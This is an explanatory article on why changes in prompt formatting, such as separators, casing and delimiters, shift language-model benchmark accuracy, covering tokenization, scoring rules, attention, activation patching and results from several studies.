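# Why Prompt Formatting Changes Cause Large Accuracy Swings in Language Models

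## Prompt formats, accuracy and the inner workings of a transformer

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and predicts how it continues. Researchers test a model by putting benchmark questions into prompts and measuring its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. A prompt's content is the instruction, the question and sometimes a set of answer options. Its format is everything else, including separators, spacing, line breaks, the casing of field names and the symbols that label the options. Changing only the format can shift many models' accuracy on the same questions by tens of percentage points, even though the format hardly matters to a person.

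Here is one multiple-choice item, adapted from an example in *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on how to score such items:

```
Question: In which form does silicon most often occur in nature?
A. Metallic element
B. Sulfide
C. Fluoride
D. Oxide
Answer:
```

And here is the same item with other casing and punctuation in two places:

```
QUESTION- In which form does silicon most often occur in nature?
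A. Metallic element
B. Sulfide
C. Fluoride
D. Oxide
ANSWER-
```

"Question" and "Answer", with the punctuation that follows them, are field markers, which label the text that comes next. We call the two versions the "colon format" and the "hyphen format".

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 among the models that use byte pair encoding. This method builds the vocabulary by merging character sequences that often occur side by side, so common words become single tokens while rare ones stay split into several.

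The tokenizer of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, splits "Answer:" into two tokens, "Answer" and ":". Each vocabulary entry stands for one exact string, so the tokenizer uses different tokens for "ANSWER-", with one or more for the capitalized word, depending on the vocabulary, and a separate one for the hyphen. The last lines of the two formats therefore share no tokens.

Casing can also change how many tokens a word takes. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) shows that "signature" is a single token when it is in lower case and follows a space, while "SIGNATURE" is split into "SIGN" and "ATURE". In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), the tokenizer of Google's Gemma-2 produces ten tokens for a short sentence and fourteen for the same sentence in scrambled casing. A leading space can also change which token is used. In Llama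 3.1, "D" is token 35, and "D" with a space in front is token 423.

### Few-shot prompts and families of formats

Benchmarks often use few-shot prompts, which put a few solved examples before the question. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) build such a prompt from an instruction, followed by the solved examples and the open question, whose answer field is left empty. These parts are separated by a delimiter, a character or string that here consists of one or two line breaks. The examples and the open question share one format, so a format change applies to all of them. With five solved examples, moving the silicon item from the colon format to the hyphen format changes twelve field markers.

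Sclar and colleagues define the possible formats with a small grammar. A field consists of a descriptor such as "Answer", a rule for its casing, a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Lists of options also have a numbering style (letters, digits, Roman numerals) and a wrapper, as in "(A)", "[A]" or "A)". The grammar can vary a descriptor's casing but not its wording, so all the formats it generates for a task should mean the same thing. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. The grammar also excludes some layouts that few people would write, such as one with a line break after every marker but none between fields.

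An atomic change alters one formatting choice and holds all others fixed. Switching from the colon format to the hyphen format is not atomic because it changes both casing and separator, and either could cause a difference in accuracy. The spread is one model's highest accuracy minus its lowest on one task across a set of formats. If three formats give 48, 61 and 70 percent, the spread is 22 percentage points. Adding a fourth format can widen the spread but cannot shrink it, so the spread from a small sample of formats is a lower bound on the spread across all of them.

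### Three ways to score an answer

Accuracy presupposes a rule for deciding which option the model chose, and evaluators use several.

Text matching compares the text a model generates with the expected answer. In the variant that Sclar and colleagues call exact prefix matching, the output must begin with the expected answer, ignoring differences in casing, spacing and line breaks. For the silicon item, "D" and "d" pass, while "The answer is D" and "Oxide" fail, though a human marker would accept the last two.

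Probability ranking dispenses with writing. The evaluator takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token after the prompt $S$ and counts as its answer the valid option with the highest one:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t \in \{A, B, C, D\}} P(t \mid S)$$

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.02, B and C 0.01 each and D 0.05, with the remaining 0.91 spread over other tokens, most of it on "The". Probability ranking selects D and records a correct answer. Text matching would probably record an error, since the most likely output begins with "The". *In Case You Missed It* (2024) describes probability ranking as a choice restricted to the given candidates. This restriction is why it gives usable results even for base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions.

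Evaluators can rank the full text of each option instead of its letter. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) calls the first method string scoring and the second label scoring. An option such as "Metallic element" spans several tokens, so its score is the sum of the log probabilities of those tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. Longer options tend to score lower because they add more negative terms, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) divides the sum by the number of tokens. All forms of ranking need access to the model's probabilities. For closed models, whose probabilities were unavailable, the same paper used generated text instead.

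The remaining method uses a second language model to judge the output. The judge may only extract the chosen option from a free-form reply, as *Mind the Gap* describes, or it may grade the reply, often on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, according to *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025). A judge can give credit for "The answer is D" when text matching cannot, but it also needs a prompt with its own format.

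What a drop in accuracy between two formats means therefore depends on the scoring rule. Under text matching, the model may have favored a wrong option, or it may have favored the right one but worded it differently. Under probability ranking, only the order of the options by probability affects the score.

### From tokens to output probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process a token sequence in a stack of layers. When the silicon item enters, each token number selects a vector from a table that the model learned in training. Every layer then updates these vectors. The vector that the transformer holds for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

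$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $f_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward block, which transforms information already in the token's vector. Each component adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this running sum, called the residual stream, as the shared channel through which the components exchange information.

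Attention is the step at which a field marker can affect the rest of the prompt. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel with separate learned matrices. A head computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one token's update draws from another token in one head. For token $i$ drawing on token $j$ it is

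$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ the key of token $j$ and $d$ the length of these vectors. This function is the softmax. It makes all weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights and writes the result, after one more matrix, into the hidden state of token $i$.

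Because the weights must sum to 1, changing one token's score changes the weights of all the others. For example, a token might draw on only three tokens: a field marker with a score $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ of 2, an option with a score of 1 and a word of the question with a score of 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a different field marker scores 1 instead of 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The option's weight rises by about three quarters, although neither the option nor its score has changed.

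*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes how attention heads draw on the current position and all earlier ones, while feed-forward blocks process each position separately. Hidden states before the first changed token are therefore identical in both formats. In the hyphen format, the change begins with the first word, so it can affect the hidden state of every token in the item. If only the last line differed, the hidden states of the question and the options would stay the same, and the entire effect would have to arise in the final few tokens. A marker that splits into more tokens also shifts everything after it to later positions.

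After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix with one column for each vocabulary entry. This produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Another softmax turns the logits into the output probabilities used for probability ranking. The last token is a colon in the colon format and a hyphen in the hyphen format. Its hidden state must contain whatever the model has computed about silicon, the four options and the letter of the correct option.

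One hypothesis is that the information gets there through anchor tokens, which are delimiters, field markers or label words whose hidden states gather information that later tokens use. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed this for label words, the answers in the solved examples of a few-shot prompt, such as "Positive" after a film review. On their account, a label word collects the content of its example in the shallow layers, near the input, and the model draws on the label words in the deep layers to form its prediction at the last token of the prompt. If field markers and delimiters work similarly, changing a marker changes the vector at the position where an example's content is supposed to accumulate.

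### Observed changes and causes

Suppose a model answers less accurately in the hyphen format, and its last token also puts less attention weight on the list of options. The lower attention weight may cause the loss of accuracy. Alternatively, the new tokens may reduce both separately, with accuracy falling because of changes elsewhere in the network. Comparing runs in the two formats cannot distinguish these explanations, however many items are compared. To test whether attention is the cause, someone has to change the attention weight while keeping the prompt fixed, and see whether the answers change.

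Wang and colleagues used both kinds of test. They measured the correlation between attention to the label words and the predicted label. They also set the attention weights from label words to all earlier words to zero in chosen layers, which directly blocks the supposed gathering of information. This kind of deletion is called ablation. It is imprecise because an activation (any internal value of the network, such as a hidden state or the output of a head) carries many kinds of information, and ablation removes all of them.

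Activation patching, a more selective method, copies an internal activation from one run into another to test whether it causes a difference in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that applies directly to formats. If a colon format works better than a hyphen format, the researcher runs the item in the colon format and stores the activations. She then runs it in the hyphen format, replaces one activation, such as the output of a single head at the last token, with the stored one, and lets the computation continue. Because the content is the same in both runs, the patch transfers only what the format has changed. Matching positions between the runs can be difficult because the two token sequences may differ in length. The last token has an obvious counterpart, but for tokens in the middle of a split field marker, the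 researcher has to decide which positions correspond.

Patching from the good format into the poor one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary for keeping it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose a correct answer needs one head to locate the right option and another to supply its letter, and the hyphen format disrupts both. Repairing either head alone then restores nothing, but damaging either head in the good run loses the answer. If each head could instead produce the answer alone, repairing one would fully restore it and damaging one would do no harm.

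For a whole benchmark, the effect of a patch from the good format into the poor one can be expressed as the recovered share, the part of the accuracy gap between two formats that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{\text{patched accuracy} - \text{poor-format accuracy}}{\text{good-format accuracy} - \text{poor-format accuracy}}$$

If accuracy is 80 percent in the good format, 50 percent in the poor one and 65 percent after the patch, then $R = (65 - 50)/(80 - 50) = 0.5$, so the patch has closed half the gap. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) normalizes patching effects in the same way, with 0 for no restoration and 1 for full restoration, but uses logit differences instead of accuracy. $R$ is negative if the patch lowers accuracy, and it exceeds 1 if the patched run is more accurate than the good format.

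The recovered shares of different components cannot be added together, because two heads that can each recover the whole gap alone would both score 1, while two heads that need each other would both score 0. $R$ is also unstable when the gap between the formats is small. If the gap is only 2 points, a chance fluctuation of 1 point shifts $R$ by 0.5. For this reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, kept only prompt pairs whose scores differed by at least a set amount.

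Accuracy is also a coarse measure of a patch's effect. If the right option trails by 3 logits and a patch makes up 2 of them, the answer is still wrong and accuracy doesn't change, while a patch that adds much less can raise accuracy by correcting the answer in a closer case. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for exploring a network and accept accuracy for confirming a finding. When the goal is to explain a swing in accuracy, the share of accuracy a patch recovers is at least measured in the same unit as the swing.

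A high recovered share $R$ can also be uninformative. If we copy the last token's final hidden state from the good run, $R$ is always 1 under probability ranking, because the output probabilities depend only on that state. This patch replaces the result of the computation, so it doesn't show where the computation went wrong. $R$ becomes more informative as the patch gets smaller, such as a single head, layer or field marker.

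Changing a prompt's format always changes the model's internal activations, even when accuracy stays the same, because the new tokens select different vectors and each later layer builds on them. Researchers who find an internal difference between two formats therefore still have to test whether that difference causes the drop in accuracy.

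## How large the accuracy swings are

Sclar and colleagues carried out the first large study of format changes in isolation. They chose 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. In 19 tasks the model picks from a list of options, and in the other 34 it assigns a text to a category. For each task they drew ten random formats from their grammar and measured accuracy on a set of 1,000 items. The solved examples and their order stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy came from the format. They tested LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo.

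The median spread was 7.5 percentage points under probability ranking, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. In every LLaMA-2 setting, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points. The effect persisted with larger models, with instruction tuning, and with five solved examples instead of one.

### Searching hundreds of formats

Ten formats are a small sample of what the grammar allows, but evaluating hundreds of formats on every item takes a lot of compute. Sclar and colleagues therefore wrote FormatSpread, an algorithm that searches for the best and worst formats within a fixed number of evaluations. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's possible accuracy. To find the best format, it draws a random value from every distribution in each round, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution.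 It therefore tests promising formats on more items and soon stops testing poor ones. It uses the second half of the evaluations to search for the worst format in the same way. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, its estimate of the spread between the best and worst formats was within 1 point of the true value, while dividing the items equally among the formats gave an estimate that was off by up to 4 points.

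Over 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median accuracy spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, but it was scored by exact prefix matching because OpenAI did not give access to the full probabilities. LLaMA-2-70B's figures are higher partly because it was tested on more formats, since going from 10 formats to 20 widens the spread by 5 points or more in about 17 percent of tasks.

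A spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, and most users will never use either. For 30 tasks, Sclar and colleagues plotted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B in 500 formats. The standard deviation across formats was about 4 points in the median task. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, two formats picked at random differ by about 4.5 points on average. That average is a better estimate of the effect of swapping one reasonable template for another than a maximum spread of 76 or 88 points.

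The extreme cases also differ from the typical ones in that their worst formats score far below chance. In task 280, the model reads a short passage and decides whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. LLaMA-2-70B scored 84 percent in its best format and 4 percent in its worst, while guessing would give about 25 percent. In task 297, which has two options, the best format gave 51 percent and the worst 3 percent. Scores this far below chance mean that the format made the model consistently choose wrong options, for instance a label that is rarely correct. The 48-point spread in task 297 can't be a loss of ability, because even the best format was no better than chance.

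A small spread can also be misleading, because a model that can't solve a task and guesses evenly will score near chance in any format. On task 1678, a set of problems with five options, LLaMA-2-70B scored 21 percent in both its best and its worst format, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

### How much spread sampling noise can create

Even if format had no effect at all, ten measured accuracies would not be identical. Suppose that each of ten formats has a true accuracy of 50 percent and that we test each on its own random sample of 1,000 items. The standard error of one measured accuracy is

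$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 1.58 \text{ points}$$

The expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten independent normal draws is 3.08 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1.58 points, noise alone would produce an expected spread of $3.08 \times 1.58 \approx 4.9$ points. At a true accuracy of 80 percent, that spread would be 3.9 points. A median spread of 7.5 points would not be very impressive against 5 points of noise.

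Sclar and colleagues, however, tested all formats of a task on the same items. A sample with many hard questions then lowers the accuracy of every format together, which leaves the differences between formats untouched. Only items that the model answers correctly in one format and wrongly in another can contribute to a difference. If these make up a share $d$ of the items, and the two formats are equally accurate overall, the standard error of their difference is

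$$\sigma_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Let $d$ be the share of answers whose correctness differs between two formats. When formats are tested on separate samples at 50 percent accuracy, $d$ is effectively 0.5 and the standard error is 2.2 points. If a format change alters the correctness of only 10 percent of the answers, the standard error falls to 1.0 point, and the expected spread over ten formats falls from 4.9 to 2.2 points. If it alters 20 percent, the expected spread is 3.1 points.

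Measurements by Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* suggest that 10 to 20 percent is a realistic range for these swings. They gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families many variants of the same questions and recorded how often each model returned its own most frequent answer. When they changed separators, spacing, casing and layout on questions with a fixed correct answer, this rate was 0.873, so about one answer in eight differed from the most frequent one. Some of those differences only replaced one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

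The median spread of 7.5 points across ten formats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If 10 to 20 percent of answers change between formats, we estimate that a spread of about 7 points would remain on new items after subtracting the noise variance. Subtracting the noise expected if each format were tested on a separate sample would still leave 5.7 points. These estimates are rough because they assume normal distributions and treat the median spread as a mean, but they show that sampling noise can't account for most of the typical swing.

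This kind of noise matters only when we generalize the results to other items. If the evaluator ranks option probabilities and reruns the same 1,000 items, the model should give the same answers, apart from tiny numerical differences. A 7.5-point spread is therefore a real difference on those items, but the winning format might not win on another 1,000.

The format with the highest overall accuracy is probably not the best on every question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) separated the variation in results due to the prompt template from the variation due to the interaction of template and question. The interaction accounted for 54 percent of the variation per question on average, and a single template was rarely best or worst on all questions. The templates differed in wording as well as layout, so the percentage may not carry over to pure format changes. The result is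 still consistent with each format helping on some questions and hurting on others, with a much smaller net effect on accuracy.

### Single changes and their unpredictable effects

For each of the 53 tasks, Sclar and colleagues also sampled 30 atomic changes. Of these, 11 percent moved accuracy by at least 5 points under probability ranking, and 24 percent did under exact prefix matching. Most atomic changes therefore had little effect, but some caused swings that were among the largest in the study. The following examples all use probability ranking.

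| Task | Atomic change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | Drop the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| 317 | Add a space after each double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| 190 | Label two sentences A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| 904 | Remove the space after each double colon | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| 322 | Change field names from upper to lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
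| 279 | Change field names to upper case | 37.2% | 44.1% |

Adding a space after a double colon helped in task 317, but removing it helped in task 904. Capital letters lowered accuracy in task 322 and raised it in task 279. The effect of colons can reverse even within task 280. In the paper's examples for exact prefix matching, the format with colons scored 61.2 percent and the one without them scored 33.2 percent. Neither set of examples names the models used, so the results may come from different models, but they show that dropping colons does not always help.

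Sclar and colleagues then looked for individual formatting choices that are good or bad regardless of the rest of the format. They evaluated LLaMA-2-7B in 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks and grouped the accuracies by one choice at a time, so the accuracies of all formats with the same separator, for example, formed one distribution. They called two options for a choice strongly different if their distributions, excluding outliers, did not overlap, and weakly different if the middle halves of the distributions did not overlap.

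The choice of separator between a field name and its text strongly affected accuracy in 22 percent of tasks, and the choice of numbering style, such as letters or Roman numerals, did so in 10 percent. Casing and the brackets around option symbols had no strong overall effect in any task. Casing can still change accuracy, as it does in tasks 279 and 322, but its effect depends on the other choices in the format, so the gains and losses largely cancel across 500 formats.

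Another test used chains of three formats, with one atomic change at each step. If similar formats had similar accuracies, accuracy should often rise twice or fall twice along a chain. Three numbers in random order do this one third of the time, because two of their six possible orders qualify. The observed rates were 32.4 percent for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6 percent for the others. Sclar and colleagues concluded that the effect of one change gives little guidance for choosing the next. Some of this apparent randomness may be noise, because they measured each accuracy on only 250 items, and three quarters of atomic changes moved accuracy by less than 5 points under the scoring rule used in this test. Small chance differences could easily have changed the order of three such close accuracies.

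A format that works well on one model does not reliably work well on another. When one format beat a second on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B in 57.5 percent of cases and on Falcon-7B in 55.9 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The better format was the same on Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version in 61.1 percent of cases. Pairs of nearly equal formats pull these figures toward 50, but the agreement is still weak for models that share a training recipe or most of their weights.

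Comparing models in a single prompt format can therefore favor one of them. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points on a task, there was a 14 percent chance that another format would give the other model a lead of at least 2 points. In 76 percent of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant in a test designed for comparing models on the same items.

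*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also found that no prompt wrapper (a template that adds structure or instructions around a task) was best in every case. The most successful, a delimiter-based layout, came first in 12 of 28 combinations of model and task. The study also padded its prompts to similar lengths. The average sensitivity score was 0.391 overall and 0.394 among prompts whose lengths differed by at most 5 percent, so differences in length do not appear to cause the sensitivity.

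### Thirty delimiters on three benchmarks

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the solved examples, an even smaller change than a typical format from the grammar makes. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma, "#" and "?". They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge).

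| Model | Mean on MMLU | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC-Challenge | Spread on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8% | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.4% | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7% | 16.05 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The 23.5 figure for Qwen2.5-7B is slightly too low. It is based on a minimum of 41.5 percent, for "#", but Su and colleagues' detailed results include a lower value, 40.05 percent for "$", which gives a spread of 25.0.

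MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so noise alone would separate the highest and lowest scores from thirty independent samples of that size by less than 2 points. The swings on MMLU are far larger. ARC-Challenge has only about 1,200 questions, which raises the figure to 6 points. Testing every delimiter on the same questions lowers it, but the ARC-Challenge spreads of 1.8 and 2.6 points are still too small to show that any delimiter is better than another.

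The absolute MMLU scores are low enough to warrant caution. Llama-3.1-8B averaged only about 40 percent, where guessing gives 25. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, a close predecessor, scored between 58 and 60 percent. Su and colleagues themselves report about 57 percent for a fine-tuned Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. Their main pipeline puts all solved examples and the question into a single user message, and they acknowledge that it is not meant to produce the best possible scores.

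The delimiter cannot be the only reason for the low scores, because Llama-3.1-8B reached just 52 percent with its best one, the line break. The missing space after "Answer:" may also contribute. The settings that Su and colleagues published put nothing between this marker and the letter, so their solved examples end in "Answer:B" rather than "Answer: B". A model that already scores poorly with such a prompt may be more sensitive to an odd delimiter than it would be in a standard evaluation. The best evidence that the effect does not depend on a low baseline comes from Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 80 percent on MMLU with "!" but 64 percent with ")".

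A few delimiters also account for much of the spread. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma-2-9B scored 65 percent with "?" and between 79 and 81.4 percent with each of the other 29 characters. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 69.7 percent with the line break and between 59.2 and 61.8 percent with the others. Leaving out that one character in each case reduces both spreads to about 2.5 points. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B scored highest with the line break and "!", at 52 and 48 percent, while the other 28 delimiters scored between 33.7 and 43.7 percent. The line break, the best delimiter for this model, is also the most common way to separate examples in practice.

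On MMLU, the scores of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B are more evenly scattered, and no single character explains their spreads. Llama-3.1-70B on CommonsenseQA is the most striking case, with scores ranging from 35 to 75 percent. Its standard deviation is almost 10 points, larger than the 8B model's.

When the three smaller models in Su and colleagues' MMLU results all use the same delimiter, Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma-2-9B with the other five. An evaluator could put Llama-3.1-8B first only by giving its competitors a different, worse delimiter. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead, but in these results that can happen only if the models are given different delimiters, as when people compare scores from separate papers.

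Not every model is this sensitive. The fine-tuned 3B model's MMLU accuracy stayed between 57.0 and 58.1 percent across all 30 delimiters. Su and colleagues do not report how the model behaved before fine-tuning, so its stability may come from fine-tuning or may have already been there.

### Results on newer models

The typical effect is smaller in several newer models but has not vanished. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) repeated the approach of Sclar and colleagues on 52 tasks, using ten formats, two solved examples per prompt, and eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Under probability ranking, the standard deviation across formats, averaged over tasks, ranged from about 1.5 points for Gemma 2 9B to 4.5 points for the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. Multiplying by 3.08, as in the noise calculation, gives typical spreads of about 5 to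 14 points.

Within each family, the largest model was the most stable. Gemma's standard deviation fell from 3 points at 2B to 1.5 at 9B, and Qwen's fell from 4 points at 1.5B to 2 at 7B. Chance alone would produce about the same standard deviation as Gemma 2 9B's across ten separate samples of 1,000 items. All eight models varied more when Seleznyov and colleagues scored generated text instead of ranking probabilities, so the apparent improvement depends on the scoring rule.

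These models date from 2024. Tests on later models often report small effects, but these tests cover fewer kinds of change. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the symbols and punctuation of answer options for models that answer questions about images. Gemma-3's accuracy on the benchmark MM-Bench varied by 1.5 points, from 76.6 to 78.1 percent, across 16 combinations of symbol and punctuation mark. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026), a preliminary test found no notable difference between commas, semicolons and vertical bars as list separators.

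Kamal and colleagues found that reordering the options in a multiple-choice prompt reduced consistency more than changing its format did. Consistency was 0.485 when they reordered the options, 0.873 when they changed the format, and 0.938 when they reworded the instruction. They identify their models only by family, so these figures can't show whether recent versions are more stable than old ones.

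Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, appear to be more robust to formatting changes. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 98 percent on unchanged prompts and 98.5 percent after changes to structure and format. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 94 to 94.6 percent, while GPT-4o-mini, an older model without a reasoning phase, dropped from 89 to 81.2 percent. Reasoning alone does not explain the difference, because Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that also lacks a reasoning phase, rose from 72 to 73.2 percent.

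These figures are averages over many altered prompts, so gains in one format can hide losses in another. A model whose accuracy ranged from 60 to 80 percent could have the same average as one that always scored 70. o4-mini's average of 98.5 percent can hide less variation because so few of its answers were wrong. But a score that high also means the test was too easy to show how format affects the model on questions near the limit of its ability.

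*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested casing on harder material, including MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU. The text models included two reasoning models from 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, and the paper found that the reasoning phase made these less sensitive to casing. However, the experiment changed the casing of the answer text and its surroundings, not of field names, and left separators and delimiters alone, so it did not test the changes that produced the largest swings in older models.

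## Swings produced by scoring and tokenization

A format can lower a model's score without making the model any worse at choosing the right option. Under text matching, this happens when the evaluator's rule rejects the wording of a correct answer. Under probability ranking, it can happen when the evaluator reads the probabilities at the wrong place in the text or for the wrong tokens. Attention and other internal mechanisms can account only for the part of a swing that these scoring errors don't cause.

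### Valid answers and correct answers

We call an output valid if the scoring rule can match it to one of the options, right or wrong. Accuracy under text matching is then a product:

$$\text{accuracy} = V \times A$$

where $V$ is the share of questions with a valid output and $A$ is the accuracy among the valid outputs.

Suppose a model gives a valid answer to 95 percent of the questions in the colon format and gets 70 percent of those right, for an overall accuracy of 66.5 percent. In the hyphen format, it gives a valid answer to only 50 percent and gets 66 percent of those right, for an overall accuracy of 33 percent. Overall accuracy differs by 33.5 points, although accuracy on valid answers differs by only 4 points.

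The gap can be divided between the two factors as follows, with 1 for the colon format and 2 for the hyphen format:

$$V_1A_1 - V_2A_2 = (V_1 - V_2)\,\frac{A_1 + A_2}{2} + (A_1 - A_2)\,\frac{V_1 + V_2}{2}$$

Validity contributes 0.45 × 0.68, or 30.6 percentage points, which is 91 percent of the gap. Accuracy among valid answers contributes 0.04 × 0.725, or 2.9 points. Using averages splits the interaction between the two factors evenly. If we multiplied the difference in validity by the colon format's accuracy of 70 percent instead of the average, validity would account for 94 percent of the gap. With the hyphen format's 66 percent, it would account for 89 percent.

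$A$ is an imperfect measure of ability because the questions that get valid answers are not a random sample of all questions. If the model fails to give valid answers mostly on hard questions, $A$ mainly reflects its accuracy on easy ones. In the example's hyphen format, half the questions have no valid answer, so the model's preferred option could be right on anywhere from 33 to 83 percent of all questions.

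Some invalid outputs, such as "The answer is D", would still be acceptable to a reader. But an output that starts a new question instead of answering the original one is useless to a reader too, so the scoring rule isn't the cause of that loss.

Sclar and colleagues made a similar split in 2023. For every task and format, they recorded the share of outputs that matched any valid option. They call this share the centered mass, and it corresponds to $V$. Its correlation with accuracy under exact prefix matching ranged from 0.64 for LLaMA-2-13B to 0.96 for the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B. They conclude that when a model misses the right answer, it has very often given no valid answer.

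These correlations overstate the role of validity in format effects. Accuracy can never exceed $V$, so the two tend to rise and fall together. The calculation also pools 53 tasks with ten formats each, so part of the correlation comes from differences between tasks rather than between formats. Still, the spreads also suggest that validity matters. Under exact prefix matching, the median spread over ten formats was 12 to 28 points, depending on the model, compared with 7.5 points under probability ranking.

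Probability ranking sets $V$ to 1, because some valid option always has the highest probability. If the model always generates its most probable token and each option is a single token, a correct valid output also wins the ranking. Ranking then adds the questions on which the text was invalid but the right option came out ahead of the other options:

$$\text{ranking accuracy} = V A + (1 - V)\,B$$

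where $B$ is the accuracy of the ranking on the questions with invalid text. Suppose that $B$ is 70 percent in both formats of the invented example. Ranking then gives accuracies of 70 and 68 percent, and the gap shrinks from 33.5 points to 2. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can check for this by scoring the same runs both ways.

The formula also helps explain the conflicting results for task 280, where the format with colons did far worse under probability ranking than under exact prefix matching. Ranking accuracy should not fall that far below prefix-matching accuracy for the same model and prompt, so the two results probably come from different models or different numbers of solved examples.

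### Replacing the scoring rule with a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how evaluators score answers. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral series) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each model answered the questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates. They compared rule-based scores with the verdicts of a judge model, which was given the question and decided whether the tested model's output matched the reference answer.

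The largest contrast came from Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. Under the rule-based score, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, or 17 points. That can't be right, because twelve values with a standard deviation of 0.5 points can be at most about 2.5 points apart. A range of 1.7 points would fit.

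The ranking of the models also became more stable. For every pair of templates, Hua and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average correlation for each benchmark, with the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Models | Rule-based score | Correlation, rule-based | Correlation, judge |
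|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | Probability ranking | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | Probability ranking | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | Probability ranking | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 closed | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All 7 | Parser for mathematical expressions | 0.96 | 0.96 |

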